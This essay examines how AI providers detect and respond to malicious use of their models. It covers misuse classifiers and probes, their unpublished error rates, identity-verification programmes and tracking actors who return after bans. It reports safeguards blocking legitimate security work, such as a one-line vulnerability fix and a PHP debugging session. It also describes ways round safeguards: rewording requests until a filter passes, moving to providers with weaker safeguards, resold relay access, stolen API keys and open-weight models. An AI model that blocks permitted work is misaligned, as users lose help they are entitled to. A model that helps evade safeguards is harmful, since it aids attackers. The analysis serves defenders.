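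The fraction counts only known implementations and gives a rare method the same weight as one that nearly every attacker uses, so 2/8 could be adequate if those two implementations account for most attacks. Feffer's calculator automatically scores a rule's precision by looking up standard values for each kind of log and field. The score is not an error rate, so a company still has to run the rule on its own network to learn how many false alarms it raises there.

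Cunningham and Feffer deal with the earlier choice of what to record. They rate data sources by how detailed, noisy and prompt they are, how hard they are to evade, how many implementations they reveal and how much context they add. They first scored sources for one technique at a time, but moved to groups of ambiguous techniques with a shared objective because attackers don't use techniques one at a time. That supports the case for linked detection, though the paper gives no figures for how much it reduces false alarms.

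### Classifiers, probes and investigations

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has added real-time safeguards to its most capable models since the study of banned accounts. These safeguards block prohibited activity one request at a time. Anthropic also uses probes to look for the techniques that were associated with high risk scores.

A probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of the text. As a language model processes a request, it represents the words as long lists of numbers. To build a probe, engineers typically record these numbers for requests already labelled harmful or harmless, then fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. The formula gives each new request a score, which they compare with a threshold. Because the model computes the numbers anyway, a probe adds little computation. It may also detect a reworded request if the model represents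 both versions similarly. But it can't recover facts that the model was never given, so it fails on the request for Greek names, just as a text filter does.

The 832 banned accounts supply plenty of malicious examples, but a detector also needs labelled examples of legitimate people doing similar work. A detector trained to distinguish malware developers from users who wanted recipes and holiday plans would probably respond to anything about security. It might do very well in a test against ordinary users and still flag most penetration testers.

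Guru and colleagues are also developing signals for orchestration. A provider can build a detector without a catalogue entry, and for orchestration it may have to.

Blocking individual requests can stop harm before it happens, but the attacker learns at once that something triggered the filter and can reword the request until it gets through. An investigator who reviews the account later gives no such feedback, though by then the attacker may have what they wanted. Combining the two helps because a long run of blocked and reworded requests is a useful signal, even if one block means little.

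When a request is less clear-cut, Anthropic sometimes switches to another model instead of refusing. While van de Meer was working in Claude Code in September 2026, a classifier labelled his session "cyber", and the older Opus 4.8 took over from Opus 5.5. He hadn't been planning any offensive cyber work. He had also triggered the safeguard several times while tracking down a crash in the programming language PHP. According to the on-screen message, the safeguards can flag work unrelated to security. Switching someone to a weaker model is a milder penalty than a ban, so the company can set a lower threshold for it, but the lower threshold also means that the filter affects more people.

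### Missing error rates and a paused release

There appear to be no published figures for how many attackers these classifiers miss in live traffic, or how many legitimate users they stop. Guru and colleagues describe what the safeguards look for but not how often they are wrong. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for the automated process that found the malware developer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either company is closer to the broad detector or the linked one.

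Part of the reason may be that misses are hard to count. In the illustrative example, the linked detector misses 40 malicious accounts among the roughly 999,840 it doesn't flag. A reviewer picking unflagged accounts at random would have to read about 25,000 to find one, and might not recognise it. A more practical test is to have security staff pose as attackers and count how many of their attempts the detector catches. This only measures performance against attacks the staff thought of, but it is still much better than having no number.

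False alarms are easier to estimate than misses, since a provider can review a random sample of flagged accounts. It could publish the estimate without revealing what triggers the detector. It might reasonably keep the details of its misses private, because they would help attackers.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

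This is strong evidence that Anthropic considered the problem serious, because it was willing to delay product launches. But the statement doesn't specify the standard. The classifiers may have missed too many attackers, stopped too many legitimate users, or worked adequately for existing models but not for more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the general aim as making sure safety measures keep up with development, which is consistent with all three possibilities.

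CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extended to the classifiers and a sample of their decisions, outside evaluators could publish error rates without publishing anyone's conversations.

### Defenders who meet the filters

False alarms mainly affect people whose work resembles an attack. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a software engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. Claude Code found one that could be fixed by changing a single line, but the safeguards then stopped the work and referred him to an exemption programme. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open model hosted in the European Union.

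Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on systems that the user owns or operates, and a block doesn't count as a violation. The help page that van de Meer describes also says that searching source code for vulnerabilities should still work on the main models, unlike writing exploits or scanning compiled programs. So the engineer's request may have been blocked by mistake. Yet Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Users may understandably not know whether a request will be blocked.

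As Cornelißen points out, this is one person's experience, and the engineer didn't say which Claude model he used. His blog post received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, which suggests that many readers cared about the problem but doesn't show how many had encountered it. It matters more that he went to another model to fix a flaw, because someone planning to exploit one could do the same. The block would then delay both of them, and Anthropic could no longer observe the person it might have wanted to watch.

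Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models with fewer blocks. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded the programme to three levels of access. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), the programme lets participants test the company's most powerful models with fewer safeguards.

Under the programme, Anthropic blocks prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale, even for approved users. These uses have hardly any defensive purpose. By default, Anthropic also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability during an authorised test, but it can allow this work for approved users.

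To apply, van de Meer had to show government photo identification, describe his work and supply evidence that others could check, including his blog and public profiles. Anthropic's safeguards team reviews applications, which are free. Only an administrator can apply, and approval belongs to the organisation's account, so a person who changes jobs does not keep it. Van de Meer thought the restriction was right despite the interruption, and said he would have worried more without one.

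Verifying users gives a provider some of the evidence that prompts lack. In the earlier example, 500 penetration testers reduced the share of correct flags to 9%. If the provider verified 400 of them and reviewed their accounts separately, 260 flags would remain, and 23% of them would be correct. The share would rise because the detector would screen fewer innocent people who resemble attackers, although the detector itself would be no better.

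This works only if attackers can't easily pass the checks. Jasper Sleet already uses stolen identity documents and, according to Microsoft, fake developer portfolios, which are close to what an applicant needs. Forging a career is still much harder than opening an account, and a failed application could expose the forgery. Requiring public evidence may also exclude some honest people, such as a student with no published work or a tester whose clients insist on secrecy. A criminal who steals a login from an approved organisation might also get its reduced filters.

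### The privacy cost

Fewer blocks can also come with closer monitoring. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says that security specialists in the programme accept more surveillance of their activity in exchange for access to Claude without its filters. When van de Meer applied, he had to let Anthropic retain his data, and organisations whose agreements prevented this were not eligible. This is awkward for penetration testers, whose conversations may describe unrepaired weaknesses in a client's network. A store of those conversations would be a valuable target for the groups the provider is trying to catch.

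The accuracy of a detector affects privacy as well as workload. If employees read every account that the broad detector flags, they would read the conversations of 9,999 innocent people to find 90 attackers. With the linked detector, they would read those of 100 innocent people. But the linked detector needs a history of each account, so the provider may have to retain more data about everyone.

Anthropic has tried to reduce this conflict for business customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. In principle, a classifier can check a request while the model is processing it, without anyone storing the text. Recognising a sequence of requests that unfolds over several weeks is harder, because the provider has to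 keep some information between requests. It could keep only a score or a category for each request and add them up. But if it then suspended an account by mistake, neither the customer nor the provider's own reviewers could check the provider's records to see what the user had asked.

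## Whether conduct identifies an actor who returns

Even a correct suspension may not keep a fraudster out for long. When a new account starts making similar requests, the provider might conclude that the new user is also committing fraud or that the same person has come back, but good evidence for one conclusion can be poor evidence for the other.

Anthropic traced nine accounts to a small group in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight were used only for ordinary freelance work, so a detector for weapons development could not have found them, and Anthropic needed other evidence to connect them to the group. The opposite problem, where a provider is sure that someone is writing malware but has no idea who it is, is probably more common.

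A provider that can recognise a returning fraudster can act on the first familiar detail, possibly before there is another victim, whereas one that can only detect misuse has to wait until the fraudster does something incriminating again.

### Why a list of techniques identifies few people

A trait can identify someone only if it differs between people and stays the same in one person. Lists of techniques usually fail one of these conditions.

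The common techniques don't differ enough between actors to identify one who returns. In Guru and colleagues' study, writing malware, disguising code, collecting data and weakening defences each appeared in more than half of the 832 banned accounts. If these four techniques were independent, about 111 accounts would show all of them. The real number is probably higher, because a single piece of malware can involve all four.

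Microsoft's 2024 labels were no better for identifying an actor who returns. Microsoft gave Forest Blizzard, the Russian group, only two labels, scripting and reconnaissance, and it gave both to three of the other four groups.

A complete list of an account's techniques might be much more distinctive. The median account used 16 of 482 possible techniques, and few accounts are likely to share the same 16. But an actor's complete list may change from one account to the next. If the fraudster in the invented example used his first account to write emails and his second to repair the password script, the lists would differ even though he hadn't changed his methods.

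Anthropic could test this with accounts that it already knows belong to one person. If the technique lists for those accounts resembled each other much more than they resembled other people's, the lists would help somewhat to identify an actor who returns. Guru and colleagues did not run this test.

Analysts could once use sophistication as another clue to who was behind an operation, because only a well-funded team could attack dozens of organisations at once. Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable. In one of its cases, a single French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14.

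### Habits that narrow the search

Procedures carry more information. They include the actor's choice of targets, working hours and servers, as well as the language of the prompts and the wording of instructions.

An operation's targets usually narrow the suspects to people who share an interest in those targets. Anthropic linked one espionage operation to Russia partly because the operation targeted the Ukrainian government and makers of military drones. Several Russian agencies might want the same information, so the targets alone could not show which one was responsible.

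An AI provider can learn more from an actor's language than a victim can. A Chinese-speaking operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. The people he contacted saw messages in the local dialect, while Anthropic could see his instructions in Chinese.

As agents take over routine work, working hours are becoming less useful for identifying a returning actor. When a person types every prompt, the times of the requests can suggest a time zone. But one Chinese group had 13 agents collecting material on a schedule, so the times of their requests reflected the schedule and not necessarily the hours when the group's members were working.

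The best clue in the prompts that an actor has returned may be the wording of the instructions. Anthropic found that influence operators increasingly keep their instructions in files, which they reuse almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. These files can contain political doctrine, approved sources and lists of banned words. Someone who has spent weeks refining such a file has good reason to take it to a new account.

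A matching file doesn't necessarily mean the actor is the same person. In an operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group, several people used one agent platform with the same playbook in every workspace. Another influence operator was preparing a course to teach his workflow to others. If the course succeeds, a provider may see dozens of accounts that show his habits but all belong to other people.

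Some users reveal who they are. Staff at Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers in conversation. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users behind a Chinese influence campaign had ChatGPT polish work reports that described the steps they took to avoid discovery.

### How providers have linked accounts

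Anthropic and OpenAI have published several cases in which they linked accounts to one another or to a known actor, but they do not always explain how they did so.

| Case | What the provider had to connect | Published basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese monitoring of dissidents (Anthropic) | Two clusters of accounts | Shared infrastructure |
| Resold access used for research on pox viruses (Anthropic) | A new account and a banned "account farm" | Logins through the same proxies |
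| A platform that gave virologists covert access to AI models (Anthropic) | A banned operator and accounts under fresh identities | Not explained |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | 29 accounts in rotation | Not fully explained; the indicators include the actor's scripts and output format |
| Russian "Rybar" network (OpenAI) | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts and a known propaganda network | The network's own social media accounts posted the generated text |

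When the companies explain how they linked a returning actor to earlier activity, they mainly cite infrastructure or where the output appeared. None of the explanations relies on a list of techniques.

A ban may stop an operator only briefly, as the case of the virologists' platform shows. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relays that carried its traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions.

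Anthropic uses conduct to prepare for such returns. It expected the person behind the Bangladeshi operation to open more accounts, so it built detections based on how that person worked. It did the same after banning accounts in Kenya and the Central African Republic. This is a sensible precaution, but Anthropic's September report describes no case in which such a detection caught someone who had come back. Until a provider publishes such a case, it remains plausible but largely untested in public that conduct can identify a returning actor.

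Investigators outside the AI companies also rely heavily on infrastructure. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed two groups of intrusions in Latin America during 2026. One hit a Mexican transport organisation and government bodies in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 links it to earlier activity described in Gambit Security's report on the breach of Mexican government systems.

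The attackers in that campaign changed servers between February and April but kept giving their web addresses the same unusual prefix, followed by Spanish words or abbreviations that hinted at each address's purpose. The addresses appeared in security certificates, which anyone can search, so Unit 42 could follow the campaign into June. One of the servers ran a chat interface that let an operator use several companies' models.

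The other group attacked Brazilian financial organisations. It also used commercial language models, and its relay servers overlapped with those in the Mexican campaign. Unit 42 still tracks the two groups separately. This caution seems right, since two unconnected groups might rent the same relays and use popular chatbots.

OpenAI was similarly careful about the images that appeared in both "Tech and Tariffs" and an earlier Chinese operation. It thought they strengthened the impression of a connection but did not establish one.

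Unit 42 concludes that the most reliable way to track less experienced attackers who use AI is still through the mistakes they make in hiding their infrastructure. The cases in the table fit this conclusion, partly because investigators can publish only on actors they managed to follow, and actors who make no such mistakes are less likely to be among them.

### Are methods still hard to change?

Bianco expected new methods to be the hardest thing for attackers to adopt. Some recent evidence supports him. Anthropic found no entirely new technique in the cyber operations it described in September. The attackers still relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, even though AI had made the work much faster.

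Bianco put tools just below methods, but AI can help attackers replace them. The Russian espionage group that targeted drone makers gave much of this work to AI agents. The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Anthropic writes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", although it adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

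In the Brazilian campaign, Unit 42 saw attackers try nine versions of one tunnelling program within two hours, probably because the earlier ones had failed. A defender who recognised only the third version would have had very little time to benefit from doing so.

AI may also make small changes of method easier. During the Mexican intrusion, the attackers repeatedly failed to copy the files in which Windows keeps passwords. They then made backup copies of whole drives and took the files from those, using scripts that Unit 42 believes language models wrote. This changed their procedure, but both methods would still count as stealing stored credentials in ATT&CK.

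This is a particular problem for identifying attackers. Many attackers share the traits that are hardest to change, such as the need to steal passwords, while a model can most easily rewrite the traits that distinguish them, such as the quirks of a script or the wording of a prompt. Defenders can therefore keep using the top of the pyramid to detect attacks, but it becomes less and less useful for recognising attackers.

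People don't always change habits that are easy to change, and a habit can last because nobody notices it. The Mexican campaign's operators could have changed their naming prefix in minutes but kept it for months. In Kenya, the person who generated political posts in batches of exactly 50 used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops.

### Moving the work elsewhere

In Bianco's model, an attacker whose method is detected has to learn a new one or give up. Someone who uses a language model can also take the same method to another provider.

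According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu switched models while trying to copy the hacking abilities of American models. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model degraded its attempts, Zhipu's staff pursued the same goal with the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

Other actors use several companies' models from the start. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could recognise the prompt writer and ban them again without seeing the videos.

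Resold access makes it even harder to recognize an actor who returns. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a market of relays and automated sign-up tools. One group linked to China tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a relay so that several people could share them. Google's analysts mapped these services to ATLAS, which has an entry for AI service proxies.

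Suppose a relay distributes the invented fraudster's four requests at random among 50 accounts. The chance that all four reach the same account is 1 in 125,000, and the chance that at least two share an account is about 12%. A detector that looks for the whole sequence within one account would almost never find it. Some relays may keep each customer on one account, which would preserve the sequence but still mix it with other customers' work.

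A single account can mix the activity of many people. The account used for research on pox viruses belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through it in a few days. Because a behavioural profile of that account would have combined their activity, it would not have described any one of them.

In other cases, the people typing the requests don't know which model they are using. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. If one of them were a criminal whom Anthropic had banned, he could have returned to Claude without meaning to.

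Stolen API keys also create a false identity, because the activity appears to come from the keys' legitimate owners. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys for a month and rotated between them, so that his requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Conduct may still reveal the misuse, for example if a retailer's account is suddenly used to scan political websites, but it would not show who stole the key.

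Providers can respond by targeting the relays. Google recommends looking for network data associated with them, and Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts instead of banning the accounts one at a time. Anthropic also requires some suspicious users to verify their identity.

But investigators can't reliably identify an actor by its relay, because several actors may share one. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assumed that a single actor was using the relay would have mistaken three competing companies for one.

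Account prices might show whether these measures hurt threat actors. Techzine, summarising Google's September 2026 report, writes that average market prices per account doubled during the year. If bans and identity checks have made accounts scarcer, replacing one now costs a little more than the bottom of the pyramid suggests. But prices may also have risen because demand grew. A doubling also matters little to a criminal if the original price was low, and Techzine had earlier reported resold access at 40–60% below retail.

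An attacker can avoid all of these measures by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Techzine reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, ran such models on computers it had broken into. AI providers can't monitor that use, so they can't recognise the group from it. The owner of the computers might notice the extra load, and the group's eventual victims would still have their own logs.

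Actors can also use a commercial model to build a system that runs without it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a national phone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with development but did not disable the platform.

### What one provider can tell another

If actors move between companies, the companies can warn one another. In February 2024, Microsoft promised that when it detected a threat actor using another company's AI, it would "promptly notify the service provider and share relevant data." The other company could then check the findings and act under its own policies.

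The promise covers an actor Microsoft has seen using another provider's service, but it doesn't clearly cover one Microsoft has banned from its own service who may then move to a competitor. A separate, much vaguer commitment to exchange information regularly with "other stakeholders" might cover that case.

A warning of this second kind worked in the Kenyan case. OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic investigated, found an account producing political posts on Claude, and banned it. The tip mattered because neither company alone could have seen the whole history.

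Anthropic says it also shared findings with affected AI companies in 2026, about the virologists' platform and about a network of fake dating apps that used different companies' models for different jobs. Security companies have older arrangements for sharing findings. Unit 42, for example, passed its Latin American findings to the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance. The companies don't publish how often they send warnings or how many warnings lead to a ban.

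Email and IP addresses are the easiest information to share, but they are often the first to become useless. A description of conduct can stay useful for longer. For example, a provider that learns someone is producing Kenyan political posts in batches of exactly 50 can look for that pattern even if every account detail has changed.

A common vocabulary is of limited use in this warning. In ATT&CK's terms, the Kenyan activity is written content under Generate Content, the same entry as a phishing email. The entry would help the receiving company send the warning to the right team and compare it with other cases. It would also avoid the confusion that OpenAI caused when it gave "infrastructure profiling" two meanings. But the company would identify the actor by the batch size and the subject, which have to go in the free text beside the label.

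A further obstacle is that researchers use different names for actors. Other researchers use the names APT28 or Fancy Bear for the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, and Charcoal Typhoon has at least four other names. Microsoft writes that its groups "overlap" with the groups others track, since each company defines groups from its own evidence. A table of equivalent names is therefore only approximate.

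Security companies already track the Latin American campaigns under different names. Unit 42 uses CL-CRI-1131 for the activity that CloudSEK calls Operation Escaneo. Trend Micro tracks a campaign called SHADOW-AETHER-040, which began in late 2025 and targeted governments in the region. Its operators left conversations with an AI agent exposed on a server. This campaign may well include some of the same activity, but the names don't show whether it does.

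Companies also have reasons to withhold information. Sharing details of a detector could help a competitor as well as protect the competitor's customers, and publishing a list of successful attacks could embarrass the company attacked. Anthropic does not name the other American company whose safeguards Zhipu considered weak.

Privacy is a harder problem because prompts can contain a victim's stolen records or a client's secrets. If the attacker used a stolen key, the account details belong to a victim too. Privacy law may also limit what a provider can tell a competitor about someone it only suspects. Mistakes would spread as well, so a penetration tester whom one company wrongly banned could lose access to several others without knowing where the accusation started. This is why it is important that Microsoft expects recipients to verify warnings independently. Anthropic did its own investigation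 after OpenAI's tip.

### When attackers read the reports

A published finding reaches far more defenders than a private warning, but it also reaches the attackers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Search Threat Vendor Data* (2025) defines a separate technique, T1681, for attackers who look up what security companies know about them.

One of its two examples is the espionage group UNC3886, which has sometimes replaced indicators less than a week after a report disclosed them. The other is Contagious Interview, a group that registered with threat intelligence services to check for reports on its servers and to vet new servers before using them. Attackers have also found their own domain names in such services and taken the sites down, probably to avoid seizure or further investigation.

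All of these examples concern indicators. MITRE warns that attackers may also change their behaviour after reading about it, but gives no case of this. As with T1682, it advises against depending on single traces, which makes sense if methods do change more slowly than indicators.

Some behavioural details can change quickly. Anthropic published the format of the Bangladeshi operation's output, which came in batches of 15 headlines, three longer stories and 15 image prompts. A detector that looked only for those numbers would fail as soon as the operator changed them. Anthropic presumably uses other features too, but the operator now knows that Anthropic noticed the format.

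Still, there is a good case for publishing. Small AI companies and victims may not belong to any private sharing group, and outside researchers can't check or add to findings they haven't seen. Outsiders can contribute a lot. Anthropic found the Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. It could also compare a surveillance company's use of Claude with a product brochure that journalists had described in 2023.

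Companies can publish some details and share others privately. In the dating app case, Anthropic published the operators' domains but sent Apple and Google the details of how the apps evaded their reviews. A provider could do the same with returning actors, publishing the kind of operation and its general methods but giving the exact prompt wording or output format only to companies that might see the actor next. A banned actor already knows that the provider noticed something, so the most valuable information left to protect is which detail exposed the account.
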